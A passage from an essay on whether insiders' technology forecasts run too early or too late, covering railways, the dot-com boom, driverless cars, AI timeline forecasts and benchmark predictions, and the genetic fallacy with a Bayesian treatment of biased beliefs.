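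Their rule was generous in other ways too. A system counted if any developed country had tested and qualified it, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it, and the assessors could give partial credit. Some of the forecasts also contradicted one another. One writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another said there would be no such guns on ground or air platforms. Including both predictions almost guaranteed one success, regardless of how much the forecasters knew.

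The ten assessors were senior civilian scientists in the US Army. Kott and Perconti, who worked for the Army's research laboratory, concluded that long-term forecasts can help research managers decide where to invest, a conclusion that benefits people who manage long-term research. The conclusion may still be right, but I would trust the 76 percent figure more if outsiders had done the scoring, and that figure is probably near the top of the plausible range.

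In two very different sets of forecasts, those about computing and communication were more accurate than most others. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 87 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. Albright found that about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He thinks this is because computing power had already been growing and getting cheaper for years, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

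### Too early or too late?

More than half of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had not occurred by 2000. A list of this kind will always make forecasters look too optimistic, because each item is expected by a certain date and can fail only by arriving late or never. But Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They had called these innovations "very likely", and if that meant a probability of even 70 percent, about 70 of them should have appeared.

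The economist John Kay (1998) looked at the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found a similar mix in American factories, where the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of forecasts and the internet of the 1990s spread much faster than expected.

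Kott and Perconti write that TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption, reports average errors of "+3/-1 years" for forecasts ten years ahead. If the plus sign means that technologies arrived later than forecast, the forecasts tended to be slightly too early.

Insiders can also be too pessimistic. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko writes that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but that mobile phones and computers did better than even some of their inventors and promoters expected. According to a widely repeated story, consultants told AT&T around 1980 that the United States would have about 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The actual number was over 100 million.

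### Do insiders do worse than outsiders?

Wise made the most direct comparison and found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, while expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change. Everyone was less accurate about the effects of technologies than about the technologies themselves. This is a problem for claims about how special an era is, because they are mostly claims about effects.

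This shows only that insiders' extra knowledge did not help much, not that insiders are worse. It is also weak evidence of what they privately believe, because Wise could study only recorded predictions.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that insiders differed in how much they trusted the missiles' accuracy. The engineers who measured it knew how many assumptions went into the result and had doubts about it. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but did not do the measuring were much more certain. People who opposed the missiles, or who preferred bombers, were the most doubtful of all. A plot of uncertainty against distance from the technical work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

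MacKenzie sketched the curve from interviews rather than measurements, and it does not fit every field. In a 2005 study of climate modelling, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that modellers could be less critical of their own models than some of the scientists who worked with observations. People who spend years building a model usually become committed to it. Still, MacKenzie's idea is a good reason not to treat "insiders" as one group, since an engineer who has watched a prototype fail all week may give a more cautious forecast than the executive who announces it.

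The executive also needs money. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises about the future affect the present. A promise attracts funding, which pays for laboratories and staff, and rivals start work because they fear being left behind. The promise then becomes a target its makers have to meet, which sometimes makes the forecast come true. Chipmakers, for example, planned for decades around the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. A forecast made to attract investment may succeed in doing so even if its author doubts the date.

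Funding can bias what the public hears even if everybody is honest. Suppose a technology is ten years away, and five teams estimate 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years. Their average is right. But investors want their money back soon, so they fund the two teams with the shortest estimates. Those teams hire publicists and give interviews, and the public hears an average of five and a half years. A company that sells an existing product has the opposite incentive, to play down whatever might replace it.

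An insider's forecast also has several parts. The National Academies' definition of technology forecasting covers when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Whether it will make investors money and how much it will eventually matter are separate questions, and the answers can differ greatly.

### Railways in the 1840s

By 1844 Britain had some very profitable railways, and Parliament passed a law allowing the government, after 21 years, to revise the charges of new lines that paid dividends of 10 percent or more. Legislators evidently thought such profits possible, and investors certainly did. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill both bought railway shares, according to The Economist, and in 1846 alone Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new lines. Companies never built about a third of the mileage authorized during the boom.

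The investors badly overestimated the value of the railways. Railway shares fell by roughly two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, and for most of the rest of the century British railways earned about 4 percent a year on their capital. Odlyzko has argued that investors could already have seen from reliable traffic figures that there would not be enough passengers and freight to produce the profits they expected. Promoters with shares to sell encouraged them to ignore those figures.

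The rail network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, but traffic took longer to grow, and passenger journeys more than quadrupled only over the next twenty years. By then companies had spent heavily on lines that competed for the same customers, so waiting alone did not raise returns from 4 percent to 10.

The enthusiasts were right that railways were important. The boom was a poor investment, but railways did transform the country. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that doing without them in 1865 would have cost England and Wales about a tenth of national income, though much of that figure depends on how one values passengers' comfort.

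### The internet around 2000

According to The Economist, some futurologists in the 1990s expected everyone to be doing all their shopping online within a couple of years. Online sales made up about 1 percent of American retail sales in 2000 and had reached only about 16 percent by 2025.

The most expensive mistake concerned traffic. In the late 1990s people in the telecommunications industry, including at WorldCom, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman looked at the data and found that traffic was doubling about once a year. The difference over three years is enormous:

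| | Doublings in three years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 days | 10.95 | about 2,000 times |
| Every year | 3 | 8 times |

At the true rate, traffic would take about eleven years to grow as much as the industry's figure implied it would in three. Companies that laid cables to meet the claimed demand were right that people would eventually need much more capacity, but many had gone bankrupt by then. WorldCom benefited from the claim while people believed it, because it made the company's network look more valuable.

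Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, was wrong in the opposite direction. In a December 1995 column, he predicted that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he blended a printed copy of the column with liquid and ate it in front of an audience.

Technology investors as a group paid far too much during the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The Economist counts 135 big dot-com companies that failed. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent, but it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Even the enthusiasts of 1999 had a strong case that the internet would eventually be important, but investors who were right about that could still lose nearly everything by choosing the wrong company, or by selling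 the right one in 2001.

### Driverless cars since 2015

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, told an audience that his eldest son, then 11, would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. That December, Elon Musk said Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

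All these forecasts were too early, though by how much depends on what counts as arrival. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a service without drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's date. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in June 2025, in part of Austin and with an employee in the car. Zimmer's forecast was the furthest out, because he predicted widespread use. In February 2026 Waymo reported about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Lyft alone had arranged 828 million rides in 2024:

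828 million ÷ 52 ≈ 16 million a week.

More than four years after Zimmer's date, Waymo, the leader in the United States, was providing 400,000 rides a week, about one-fortieth as many as Lyft. That is still far too many to call the technology a failure.

Urmson's later remarks fit MacKenzie's picture of the engineer. In 2016 he said driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, and that both were partly true because the cars would work in some places long before others. This was a much better forecast than the one about his son.

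Gartner (2010) predicted that autonomous vehicles were more than five years away. They were still on its AI hype cycle chart 14 years later, in 2024, though an innovation often completes the cycle in three to five years. The 2010 forecast was right, but it would also have been right if the technology never arrived.

The investments have had very different results. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their joint venture, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, at the end of 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. But investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in early 2026, a valuation that could still prove wrong.

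It is too soon to judge how important driverless cars will be. They could make roads much safer and change how cities use land, or they could remain mainly a better taxi. The missed dates of 2017 to 2021 do not prove that the technology is unimportant. Online shopping forecasts had also failed by 2001, but selling Amazon shares for that reason was a mistake.

### The forecasts people remember

These cases are all famous, so they cannot show how often insiders are wrong. Railways and the internet both recovered from a crash and became important, and someone who knew only those two might conclude that a crash is a good sign. The Economist's less successful examples include carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers, which everyone was expected to own. Few people write histories of technologies like these because there is not much to tell.

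Collections of foolish predictions have the opposite problem, because they leave out the predictions that were right. People remember Metcalfe's column because he was wrong and had to eat it, but they rarely repeat what hundreds of other columnists said in 1995, which was that the internet would keep working.

Forecasters who score themselves may also remember selectively. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues were about 67 percent accurate, and that Kurzweil claimed 78 percent for himself. Hines described rereading Albright's much lower figures for Kahn and Wiener as cold water in the face.

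A better sample starts with a complete list written before the outcome was known, as Albright's did. But even this leaves out the technologies that nobody put on the list. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the technology forecasting literature. A forecaster who names ten technologies and sees eight arrive has a success rate of 80 percent, even if forty others arrived that she never mentioned.

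## Have forecasts about AI expected too much or too little?

Forecasts about AI have been badly wrong in both directions. The field's founders expected machines to match people by the 1980s. In late 2025, experts predicted that AI would take about five years to reach a programming score that a new model soon equalled. Recent forecasts are easier to judge because forecasters now more often name a test, a date or a sum of money.

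### History: always twenty years away

Some early AI researchers expected progress much sooner than it came. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation.

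People remember these predictions partly because they were bold. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction, and the experts' predictions resembled earlier ones that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes this as weak evidence that forecasters were not learning from events.

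The repeated forecast of twenty years is only weak evidence because a sensible forecaster could also keep making it. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI, if it has not arrived yet, has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it does not arrive within 20 years is then 0.966²⁰, or about one-half. If it has not arrived after a decade, the forecaster will still give it even odds of arriving within the next 20 years, but will have learned nothing about how close it is.

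Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That finding rests on a spreadsheet error, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column that seemed to identify experts actually recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the data by what people did:

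| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ. The people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, were the most optimistic. Their optimism doesn't show whether they knew more or less than the others, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it.

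In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined several well-known cases, found that experts were generally overconfident, and trusted explicit models more than expert judgement.

### Test scores that rose faster than expected

Many forecasters now predict scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and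 Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The experts were too cautious, but this comparison exaggerates their error. A commenter on the post noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If those 15 were a random sample of hard problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 15 to 58 percent. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The question also counts the best score on any set, so a later, harder set cannot lower the result.

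The Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

People who follow AI closely did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with what happened. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

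| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
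| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the true figure would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, whereas it grew to 4.8 times that figure in a year.

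Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion. People who think about AI all day may have expected everyone else to start worrying about it too.

### Developers who felt faster

Higher test scores for AI do not necessarily mean that it makes people faster at their jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

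The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with AI. For a task that takes two hours without it, these percentages mean:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' impression afterwards | 96 minutes |
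| Measured | 143 minutes |

The measured times came from the programmers' own records of each task. Those records showed that AI had slowed them down, but the programmers still believed afterward that it had sped them up.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other kinds of work. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had very high standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before.

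The result was soon out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group took 18 percent less time with AI and the new group 4 percent less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The true benefit was probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks for this reason, and some refused to take part.

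An experiment can miss a large benefit from AI if participants withhold some of their tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to half an hour each. With AI, the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5 percent. If she keeps those three tasks out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the researchers will measure no saving.

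METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Surveys don't settle the question either. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

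### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In 2021 Kokotajlo had described how AI might develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. Its author also worked on AI 2027, but he lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo had expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he had expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come.

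In early 2026 the team compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario has coding automated 21 months after publication and superintelligence after 33. At 65 percent of the pace, those become:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors thought the real dates would be somewhat later, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

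The 65 percent is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but had reached only 74.5 percent. The authors averaged the results by category, but averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 percent, largely because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

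Progress looked particularly slow in how much AI was speeding up AI research. But AI 2027 came out before METR's trial, and AI Futures Project later decided that it had overestimated the speed-up at the starting point. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Part of the apparent slowness therefore came from correcting the starting estimate.

AI progress could be slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and still match what the team expected. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, the team's rough median for a superhuman coder was 2028.

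### Predictions by company leaders

In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor rates the first prediction as mostly false and the second as false "in the relevant sense". Musk's prediction is hard to score because AI was already better than people at some things and much worse at others. Amodei's is also hard to score, since he didn't specify whose code he meant and lines of code are a poor measure of how much of the work AI is doing.

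Most of the dated predictions about 2025 that Taylor collected overestimated AI progress, though her own underestimated it. She notes that this is a convenience sample, and that people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to think AI will be impressive. Some larger claims can soon be checked. In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 at the latest, and Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

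Experts outside the companies are usually more cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

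### Timelines that moved both ways

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026.

The two questions are very different. The Metaculus one requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a kind of Turing test and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little reason to attempt that combination, so the forecast date can move later even while AI improves quickly. It will also tend to move later the longer nobody passes the tests.

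A question's wording can change forecasts more than a year of AI progress does. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for automating all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for automating all tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. One commenter makes a similar criticism of LEAP in a discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, arguing that the baseline scenario shown to the panel was already too optimistic about AI, which makes the panel's answers hard to interpret.

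The AI 2027 team's timelines grew longer during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that he had moved it to mid-2028. One reason was new data suggesting that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Impressed by a new model, Kokotajlo also judged that AI would need to handle one-year tasks, instead of three-year tasks, before it could replace programmers. This lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, from the forecast without any change in the measured trend.

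### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

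Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. At the start of the year, the scenario had looked particularly far ahead of reality on this measure. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 percent.

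METR's evidence is difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also depends on the company for access. On the other hand, its staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they were probably not just finding what they were looking for. They also didn't take Anthropic's employees at their word. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while METR's estimate for the company's overall progress was about twice the old rate, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. (Individual productivity can rise much faster than a company's progress if other parts of the work hold it up.)

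In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the longest tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

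METR and Naam could both be right. METR's estimate is for tasks with a clear goal and a way to check the answer, while Naam's is for messier work. They also studied different companies. The disagreement matters most for what happens next, because a company could double its rate of progress on tests and still need people for the parts of research that no test covers.

### What people forecast, and who they are

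The errors depend more on what people were forecasting than on who they were. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been about right or too low, with SWE-bench Verified the main exception. Forecasts about real work in 2025 were mostly too high. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long timelines.

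Revenue doesn't fit this division, since customers were paying far more for AI than even enthusiasts had expected. But revenue doesn't measure economic benefit. A company may buy AI hoping to save time, and METR's trial shows that people can be wrong about whether they have saved any. METR's November findings don't fit either, because they suggest that forecasters had begun to underestimate how much AI was helping with research.

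Different groups of forecasters have tended to make similar predictions and errors. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers, though when the two groups disagree, the experts expect more progress. In METR's trial, economists and machine-learning experts made almost the same error. The programmers doing the work came closer than either group, but they also wrongly expected AI to help.

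### Counting the forecasts

The number of forecasts is a poor guide to how much evidence they provide, because many of the errors have a common cause. In 2025, a single advance in training could raise scores in programming, mathematics and computer use at once, so someone who failed to foresee it would be wrong on several questions.

Forecasters also share information. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

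*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

If the errors in 421 people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the forecasts give about as much information as two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they give about as much as five. Nobody has reported the correlation for the 2025 survey, but its participants came mostly through one newsletter and its publisher's posts on X.

The forecasters who sounded the alarm in November 2026 were even more closely connected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them "a small world" and notes that two of the most prominent, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Cotra also works at METR, whose report was the most influential new evidence. Zvi thinks many of these people were belatedly accepting what AI companies had been saying for months (*Quickly, There's No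 Time*). If so, they were right to revise their forecasts, but a dozen revisions prompted by one report are little more than one piece of evidence.

Sceptics' evidence is also less independent than it looks. METR's first trial influenced both the low speed-up in the early grading of AI 2027 and the doubts about what programmers say of their own productivity, so these are not three separate reasons to expect less from AI. Simon and Minsky knew each other and worked in a field of a few dozen people, so their early predictions do not count as many independent failures either.

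## What does a bias show about whether a belief is true?

Even if psychologists proved that people in every age exaggerate the importance of their own time, the present could still be special. People who call every age special will be right whenever one is, just as a smoke alarm that sounds every evening will sound on the evenings when there is a fire.

Judging a belief only by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, which a handbook chapter, *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), defines as "advocating for a conclusion based solely on origin". The philosopher Maarten Boudry illustrates it with the smoking bans of Nazi Germany. The Nazis' support for these bans is no argument against banning smoking, because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

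A belief's origin can also make us trust the belief too much. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who chooses her position on gun control to win votes. Her motive does not make the position wrong, nor would the position be right just because she had given up campaign money to hold it. Similarly, a promoter with shares to sell may be right that his invention will change the world, and an engineer who gives up a good job to warn people about the invention may be mistaken.

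### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, one of the two friends who coined "chronological snobbery", called a common form of this mistake "Bulverism". His 1940s essay "Bulverism", available on the website Fish Eaters, describes an imaginary five-year-old, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy realized that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they had come to be so silly.

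Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking cannot tell whether the belief is true by studying his psychology, and has to check the sums. If the sums are wrong, psychology may help explain why.

This is good advice when there are sums to check. But suppose the accounts have burned and the only evidence of the balance is Lewis's memory. If he has always remembered having more than he had, we have good reason to trust his memory less, though this does not prove that he is poor. Judging the importance of the present is partly like this. Anyone can check growth rates now, but most of the consequences that would settle the question have not happened yet.

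The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) makes a similar argument about religion. Some researchers think that people believe in gods because the human mind is too quick to detect an invisible agent behind events. The post argues that this explanation matters because there is no incontrovertible evidence that God exists, and that it would be irrelevant if there were. Sometimes the origin of a claim is nearly all the evidence people have about it. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who cannot work out the best chess move but trusts the choice of the computer Deep Blue because they know how its program searches for moves.

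### Undercutting a reason

The philosopher John Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning* how information about a source can weaken a reason without counting against the conclusion. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, says some are not. Herbert's statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false.

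Next, Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. His statement is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes the reason to believe Herbert but doesn't show that he is wrong, because he "might have accidentally gotten it right". The person is left with the evidence they had before Herbert spoke.

Proof that people overrate their own era would weaken the step from "people think these are special times" to "these are special times". Philosophers call this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. For example, figures showing slower growth than in 1960 would rebut the claim that the economy is growing faster than ever. The philosopher Matthew McGrath points out that defeat includes cases where a reason gives less support than before, so an undercutting defeater need not destroy a reason completely.

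People sometimes argue that something historic must be happening because so many of their contemporaries feel they are living through history. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, which means inferring that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. He thinks such arguments can be sound, but a critic can fairly reply with a better explanation. Research on chronocentrism may provide one, because if people would have the same feeling in any era, we don't need a historic present to explain it.

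A bias toward feeling that one's own era is special undercuts the belief only if the belief rests on that feeling. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief, but it is also a good reason for it. Likewise, a historian may believe the present is unusual because of two centuries of growth data. Experiments on how easily people recall recent events do not undercut her reason, unless the same tendency influenced which data she chose.

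Scott Sturgeon argues that undercutting evidence works only in combination with a person's beliefs about what their own belief is based on. Casullo (2016) rejects his argument in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. Either way, a critic should find out what a belief is based on before citing a bias against it.

A belief about an era's future importance can be justified even though future events cannot have caused it. A course handout, *Epistemology of debunking II* (2026), sets out White's reasoning. Tomorrow's sunrise has not caused anyone to expect it, but the expectation is reasonable because the Earth's rotation explains both the sunrises people have seen and the one they expect. Similarly, a spreading epidemic can cause both alarm today and deaths next month, so the alarm can be good evidence of the deaths.

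### How large should the correction be?

We can work out the size of the correction in the same way as the value of the smoke alarm. Let *a* be the probability that people call their era special when it is, and *b* the probability that they call it special when it is not. The likelihood ratio of their belief is then *a* ÷ *b*, so:

odds after learning what people believe = starting odds × *a* ÷ *b*.

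Suppose there are 10,000 eras and 100 of them are special, so the starting probability is 1 percent. If *a* is 0.95, people call 95 of the special eras special. If *b* is 0.05, they also call 495 of the 9,900 ordinary eras special. They are therefore right in 95 cases out of 590, or 16 percent. The formula gives the same answer:

1 to 99 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 to 99, or 16 percent.

A bias towards seeing one's own era as special raises *b*. If *b* is 0.5, there are 4,950 false alarms instead of 495, and people are right in only 95 of 5,045 cases. The last column of this table adds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, such as a measurement that does not depend on anyone's impressions.

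| *b* | *a* ÷ *b* | Probability that the era is special | With the separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 16% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1% | 17% |

In the bottom row, people are as likely to call their era special when it is ordinary as when it is special, so their belief is not evidence either way and the probability returns to its starting value of 1 percent. Someone who had trusted popular opinion should lower their estimate from 16 percent to 1 percent, but has no reason to go lower. Most of that fall comes from the first increase in *b*. Once *b* has reached 0.5, further increases lower the probability by less than one percentage point.

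The bias does not affect the separate evidence, which raises the probability from 1 to 17 percent even when popular opinion is worthless as evidence. If the separate evidence had a likelihood ratio of 10,000 instead of 20, the final probability would be at least 99 percent in every row, and it would hardly matter how biased people were. This is the situation with smoking. But if someone chose a graph because it matched their feeling that the times were extraordinary, the graph is not fully separate evidence, and a likelihood ratio of 20 is too high.

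These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for whole eras, and the likelihood ratio of about 43 in the cable study applies to diplomatic messages. The example shows how much the answer depends on *b*, but not how biased people are.

The fact that people hold a belief is evidence against it only if they are more likely to hold it when it is false (*b*) than when it is true (*a*). If *a* were 0.4 and *b* were 0.6, for example, the probability that the belief is true would fall from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent. This could happen if the most important changes were gradual and easy to overlook, while trivial events that drew a lot of attention convinced people that their own time was historic. Klement thinks that processes that tend to produce false beliefs are rare, though he allows that teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything may be an exception.

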